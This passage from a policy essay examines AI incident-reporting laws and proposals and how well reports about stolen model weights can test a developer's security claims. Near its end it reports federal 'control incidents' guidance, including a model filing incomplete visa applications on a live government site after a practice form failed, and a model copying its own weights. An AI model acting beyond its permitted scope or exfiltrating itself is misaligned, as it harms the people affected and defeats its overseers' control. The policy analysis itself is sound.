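Sorting companies into "weak" and "secure" makes the arithmetic simple, but a company can protect its model weights well and its meeting notes badly. The OpenAI forum intrusion tested the security of research discussions, the Ding case tested the monitoring of employees, and Cathedral tested business software. None of them directly tested how well the company protected its weights.

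The attacker matters as much as the target. The gang and the spy stole the same file, but only the gang's theft contradicts Halden's announcement about criminal groups.

To test a claim of this kind, a report would have to state five facts:

- which asset the intruder reached, such as weights, research notes or customer records;
- what type of attacker it was, including its resources and any access it already had;
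- which control failed, or whether the company had no control at that point;
- how long the intruder was inside before anyone noticed;
- who noticed, whether the company's own monitoring, an employee or an outsider.

People may underrate how much it matters who discovered the intrusion. Suppose weak companies suffer 3,000 intrusions and notice 30% of them, while secure companies suffer 200 and notice 90%. If Halden reports an intrusion that its own staff found, the probability that Halden is weak is 83%. If Halden missed the intrusion and someone outside the company exposed it, the probability rises to 99%, because weak companies miss 2,100 intrusions and secure companies miss only 20. This assumes that outsiders are equally likely to expose any missed intrusion.

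Time to detection tests a different claim, that a company monitors its systems continuously. A company may say this even if it admits that it can't keep out foreign intelligence services. An intrusion by such a service that the company detected and ended the same afternoon would support the claim, while one that lasted nine months would count heavily against it.

Some of these facts are harder to establish when the intruder is an AI agent or gets in through one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends recording what agents read from and write to their memory, so that investigators can spot tampering. It also recommends recording which agent delegated a task to which, so that they can trace where a breach began. Without such records, a company could know that an agent had copied a file but not who had assigned the task.

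The short forms in the state laws require almost none of this. A report would probably identify the asset, because the company has to say why the incident qualifies. The other four facts would appear only if the company chose to include them in its description.

The California section that Counsel Stack reproduces and the New York State Senate's text both let members of the public file reports too, so a victim or a researcher could supply what the company left out. But the offices that receive these reports don't have to review them, and few outsiders would know which control had failed.

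The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, though it leaves out the type of attacker and who noticed the incident. Officials could ask for those facts later, because the Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years. But a company can keep only what it recorded at the time. act legal relays the Commission's concern that early signs of an incident are often scattered and that companies easily lose or overwrite them before realising anything is wrong.

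### Bad luck and strong attackers

A company that has suffered a breach may object that it was unlucky, or that no company could have stopped the attacker, and the illustrative figures partly support this. A secure company with a 2% risk each year has an 18% chance of at least one successful intrusion in ten years. Among ten such companies, the chance that at least one suffers an intrusion in a given year is also 18%. Some companies that did nearly everything right will therefore have to file reports.

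The objection is stronger for a company that outsiders already had good reason to trust. Suppose a thorough independent audit had convinced an official that Halden had only a 10% chance of being weak. After a report, the official should raise that to about 63%, well short of 94%. The official would have good reason to worry but could still reasonably think Halden had been unlucky.

A company with weak security can also get lucky. It has a 70% chance of going a year without an intrusion and a 34% chance of going three years in a row. Halden therefore can't attribute its one breach to bad luck and still present its three years without a breach as proof of skill.

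The official could judge Halden more accurately if the report explained how the intruder got in. Suppose that 150 of the 3,000 intrusions at weak companies used previously unknown software flaws, as did 120 of the 200 at secure companies. The two numbers are similar because good defences do little against such attacks. The other 2,850 and 80 intrusions used ordinary methods, such as stolen passwords. If companies notice and report both kinds equally often, a report of an attack through unknown flaws puts the probability that Halden is weak at only 56%, while a report of an ordinary attack puts it at 97%. Without that detail, the official's estimate stays at 94%, which is much too high if the intruder used an unknown flaw and slightly too low if the method was ordinary.

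If Halden reported a second breach unrelated to the first, the odds that its security is weak would rise from 15 to 1 to 225 to 1, a probability above 99%. But if the same gang used the same vulnerability again a month later, the second report would mostly show that Halden had been slow to fix it.

The company has an interest in calling its attacker sophisticated, and it may not know who the attacker was. *AI Security Priorities* notes that there is no clear process for working out who stole a model. An official should therefore give more weight to how the intruder got in than to the company's description of who it was. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency that would investigate the root cause of significant AI incidents. The agency's investigators could check whether the flaw really was unknown at the time or Halden had ignored an update that would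 have fixed it.

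## Would wider reporting duties give better evidence?

Wider duties would give better evidence about stolen weights, mostly because American state laws would cover thefts that have injured nobody. But a company would still have to notice the theft, and someone outside it would still have to check its account. The reforms proposed since the break-in at Hugging Face differ in how far they address these two problems.

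### Reporting a theft before it hurts anyone

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report model theft and loss of control "even in the absence of harm". Halden would then have to report both the gang and the spy. They also want a regulator to be able to write detailed rules on what counts as an incident and what a report must contain, since surprising events may become routine within a year. Officials often won't know what to ask until after an incident, so Arnold and Llerena would give them investigative powers too. An official who read that "an unauthorised party accessed model files" could demand the access logs.

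The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has a similar trigger. Representatives of both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the break-in. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Companies would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about unauthorised access to model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. That covers the gang and probably the spy, because the foreign intelligence service was not authorised to have the weights.

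The report could still be as short as California's. Until the department wrote further rules, Halden would have to give only the date, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use of a model. The bill gives the department no power to demand documents, but it requires annual independent audits of larger developers. That partly addresses the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that SB 53 lacks verification.

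The bill would also override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier version that would have overridden them for three years. The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

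For stolen weights, this looks like an improvement, since one duty that probably covers theft by a spy would replace three that don't. But New York's regulator would lose the chance to add its own requirements. The bill also doesn't tie the override to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, companies might not have to report thefts to anyone.

Congress could avoid that risk by leaving the state laws in place. SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter. Companies could then file one report instead of two, although California might not receive a copy.

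The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Better monitoring and outside checks

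On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These requirements address detection, which a wider reporting trigger cannot improve. Monitoring a model's behavior would not have caught Halden's gang, because the gang copied the model without using it. A cybersecurity requirement might have caught the gang if it covered slow transfers out of the servers that store the weights.

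California's government went further on November 18, recommending measures including wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies, so Halden could no longer satisfy the law by promising only "appropriate access controls" and keeping that promise. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

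GovAI makes seven recommendations, which together cover more of the chain than any other proposal. Besides reports of near misses and of incidents during internal use, it wants:

- independent investigations of the most serious cases;
- rules on which data developers must preserve;
- more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it;
- trials of safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences;
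- plans to fix each failure, with officials checking that companies carry them out and other developers hearing the lessons.

In Halden's case, an investigator could use preserved logs to establish that the gang had used a contractor's password. A follow-up visit could establish whether the same method would still work, which a report about last year's theft cannot. Tracing AI agents would help less, because a thief who runs Halden's model on private machines can remove any identifier Halden attached to it.

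Carnegie's advice is about implementing California's existing law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, support letting companies design their own safeguards while public bodies verify the companies' claims about those safeguards. They want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and they treat how to sort incoming reports as an early decision that will shape the system for years.

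Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that Congress could plausibly set up its own reporting regime. Thallam blames the recent testing failures on badly built test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If that is right, naming the missing standard control would be one of the most useful parts of a report. It would also make it harder for a company to present an ordinary lapse as the work of an extremely clever model.

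The federal government has started with requests. In October, a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force also put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) The guidance covers near misses, and the agencies ask companies to keep evidence and notify the government.

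The guidance focuses on "control incidents", in which an agent oversteps its limits without being told to. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when its practice form failed to load. A model that copied out its own weights would also count. The guidance treats an attack on a company's systems as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so the gang's theft would not qualify.

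### What other industries have learned

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Reporting systems can help people learn how to prevent accidents and can hold companies responsible for them. Few do both, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report their mistakes voluntarily. The study suggests running a separate system for each purpose.

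American aviation has collected reports of near misses since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

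The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the following year. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can report to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

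People who report also get some protection if the FAA learns of their mistake in another way. The agency will not fine them or suspend their licence if they reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and have had no other violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The reports revealed problems that no single airline could have seen. In 1981, NASA researchers found that more than 70% of the early reports involved a failure to pass on information, such as a misheard altitude. In 2026, OpenAI's teams similarly failed to pass on information about the agents' message board.

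NASA's system would be a poor way to test a security claim, though, because it hides which airline was involved. An AI version could warn every developer that gangs were buying contractors' passwords, but Halden's customers would not learn that Halden had lost its weights. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports, which would have the same drawback.

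Aviation also shows the value of several witnesses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Far fewer people witness the theft of a model, and thieves try to avoid leaving traces. The study leaves out security incidents, so its findings apply better to misbehaving models than to theft.

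Voluntary systems can also miss a lot. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They recommend combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public.

### Would companies investigate less?

Hoefer points out that a candid report can help people prevent the next incident, but it can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. If Halden's engineers expect a court to read their review, they may not write down that someone ignored an alarm in the second week. Halden's lawyers might prefer that there be no review at all.

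A safe harbour could reduce this problem. In the earlier example, publicly disclosing the gang's theft would cost Halden €100 million and the fine for illegal silence was €1 million, so hiding the theft was cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure was above 99%. Suppose a confidential, protected report cost only €2 million in lawyers' fees and staff time, while exposure still cost €101 million. Hiding the theft would then be cheaper only if the chance of exposure was below about 2%. Raising the fine to €10 million would barely change that figure, so in this example confidentiality matters much more than the size of the fine.

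IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also supports protection from liability. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments if they take part in good faith.

Protecting reports too broadly would mean losing other evidence. Trials and investigations have revealed details that companies left out of their own accounts, and a company should not be able to prevent a lawsuit by filing a two-sentence report. A better rule would stop officials from using the report itself against the company but let them use logs and testimony they obtained separately. The rule also should not protect Halden if the company keeps announcing that criminal groups cannot steal its weights. Preservation rules would also help, because a company that avoided writing a review would still have to keep the logs.

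### Would officials drown in trivial reports?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes this objection in its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum adds that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, and it prefers voluntary sharing for most near misses.

The objection is weak against a duty to report stolen weights. Only a few companies train frontier models, and officials would learn something very important if they received dozens of such reports a year. The objection is stronger against a duty to report near misses. The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, and a cautious lawyer could interpret that to include many events. For theft, a law could limit near misses to cases in which an intruder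 reached a system that stores or runs the weights, which would exclude phishing emails that someone deleted.

Even a fairly broad duty would produce a manageable amount of reading. If officials received 500 short notices a year, one person spending half an hour on each could read them all in just over six working weeks. Recognising which notices deserve investigation is harder, and depends more on the official's expertise than on the number of notices.

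### Would the reports help thieves?

A collection of reports about how intruders got into leading AI companies would help other intruders, and government agencies can be hacked. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security plans and vulnerability assessments for American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had copied the files, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have seen them.

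This is a good reason to be careful about what companies send and when. Halden's first notice could state which asset the thief reached but not how. The full account could wait until Halden had fixed the weakness, when it would be less useful to another gang. For the most sensitive details, an inspector could read the logs at Halden's offices and take away only conclusions. METR and Redwood's researchers worked in a similar way at OpenAI.

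Arnold and Llerena want to share reports with federal agencies and allied governments, but every recipient is another possible target. Some sharing is probably still worth the risk, because a federal intelligence agency may be the only body able to tell whether Halden's intruder worked for a foreign government.

### Would smaller companies bear the cost?

Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, thought OpenAI's proposed protections might be necessary, but he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI made much the same argument against state rules in 2025.

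Some reporting duties cost more than others. A company pays for an incident report only when it has an incident. Training a model above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations probably takes tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing, so the law does not cover very small companies. Continuous monitoring is more expensive. OpenAI says its new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The FRONTIER Act accounts for the difference in cost by requiring incident reports from every frontier developer but audits only from larger ones.

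Exempting smaller developers altogether would leave a gap, since thieves can misuse their models too. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting to extend beyond the largest developers. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

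Duplicate paperwork may be a bigger nuisance than any single duty. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites the government's count of 22 federal agencies that require cyber incident reports, only three of which accept another agency's form. Healey argues that governments should first decide what each report is for, because the purpose determines the deadline and the contents. A report meant to warn other developers about the gang would need a few facts within hours, while one meant to test Halden's security claim would need a root cause, which could take months to establish.

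### Could officials judge what they receive?

Many government agencies could not act on the reports they received today. Arnold and Llerena say states will often lack the expertise and resources to deal with national security, and that some state laws restrict sharing what officials learn about companies' internal use of models. The FRONTIER Act would create a Commerce Department office to receive reports but provides no money for it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agency able to receive reports may not be able to act on them.

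Agencies can hire people, but they compete for staff with the companies they oversee. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The federal government is also still working out the basics of incident management. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among the subjects that need more work.

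Outside auditors could supply some of the missing skill if the state chooses them or at least sets their terms. The shortage of skill is a better reason to fund staff and investigators while widening the duty than to keep the duty narrow, because officials will not learn to judge thefts of model weights if they never receive a report of one.

### Sharing among the companies instead

The Frontier Model Forum already runs a voluntary alternative. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the pilot. The agreement covers unauthorised access to models. If Halden were a member, it could therefore warn the others about the gang's method without waiting for an official to review a report.

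The Forum says the first year led to concrete security improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that details of how companies used the agreement were unclear. Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which don't include checking whether another member's public claims are true. xAI and Mistral AI do not participate.

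The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. A law could avoid this by basing the duty on the theft itself, so that telling a competitor about it would not affect whether a company has to report. Officials would then get the report and other developers would get the early warning, as in aviation.

### What no reform can repair

| Reform | What it would improve | What could still go wrong |
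|---|---|---|
| Reporting thefts before any harm | The trigger | The company never notices the theft |
| Reporting near misses | The trigger | Officials overlook the important ones |
| Monitoring and minimum security standards | Detection | Staff ignore an alarm |
| Preserving data | Detection and later investigation | Nobody searches the logs |
| Safe harbours and larger fines | The company's willingness to report | The company bets that nobody will find out |
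| Investigative powers and independent investigations | Officials' ability to judge the incident | Nobody tells the investigators that there was one |
| Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum | Detection at other companies | Outsiders learn nothing |

Whatever the law requires companies to report, Halden's claim may go untested for years unless a gang attacks the company or someone simulates a theft. No reform can guarantee that a company will notice a careful thief.

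In the illustrative figures for secure and weak companies, the reforms would let officials learn of many more intrusions, but a year without a report would be only slightly better evidence that a company is secure. With the narrow trigger, officials hear about 120 of the 3,000 intrusions at weak companies. If the trigger covered every intrusion and companies noticed 90% of them instead of half, officials would hear about 2,160. But after a year without a report, the probability that Halden is weak would still be 44%, compared with 49.7% under the narrow trigger.
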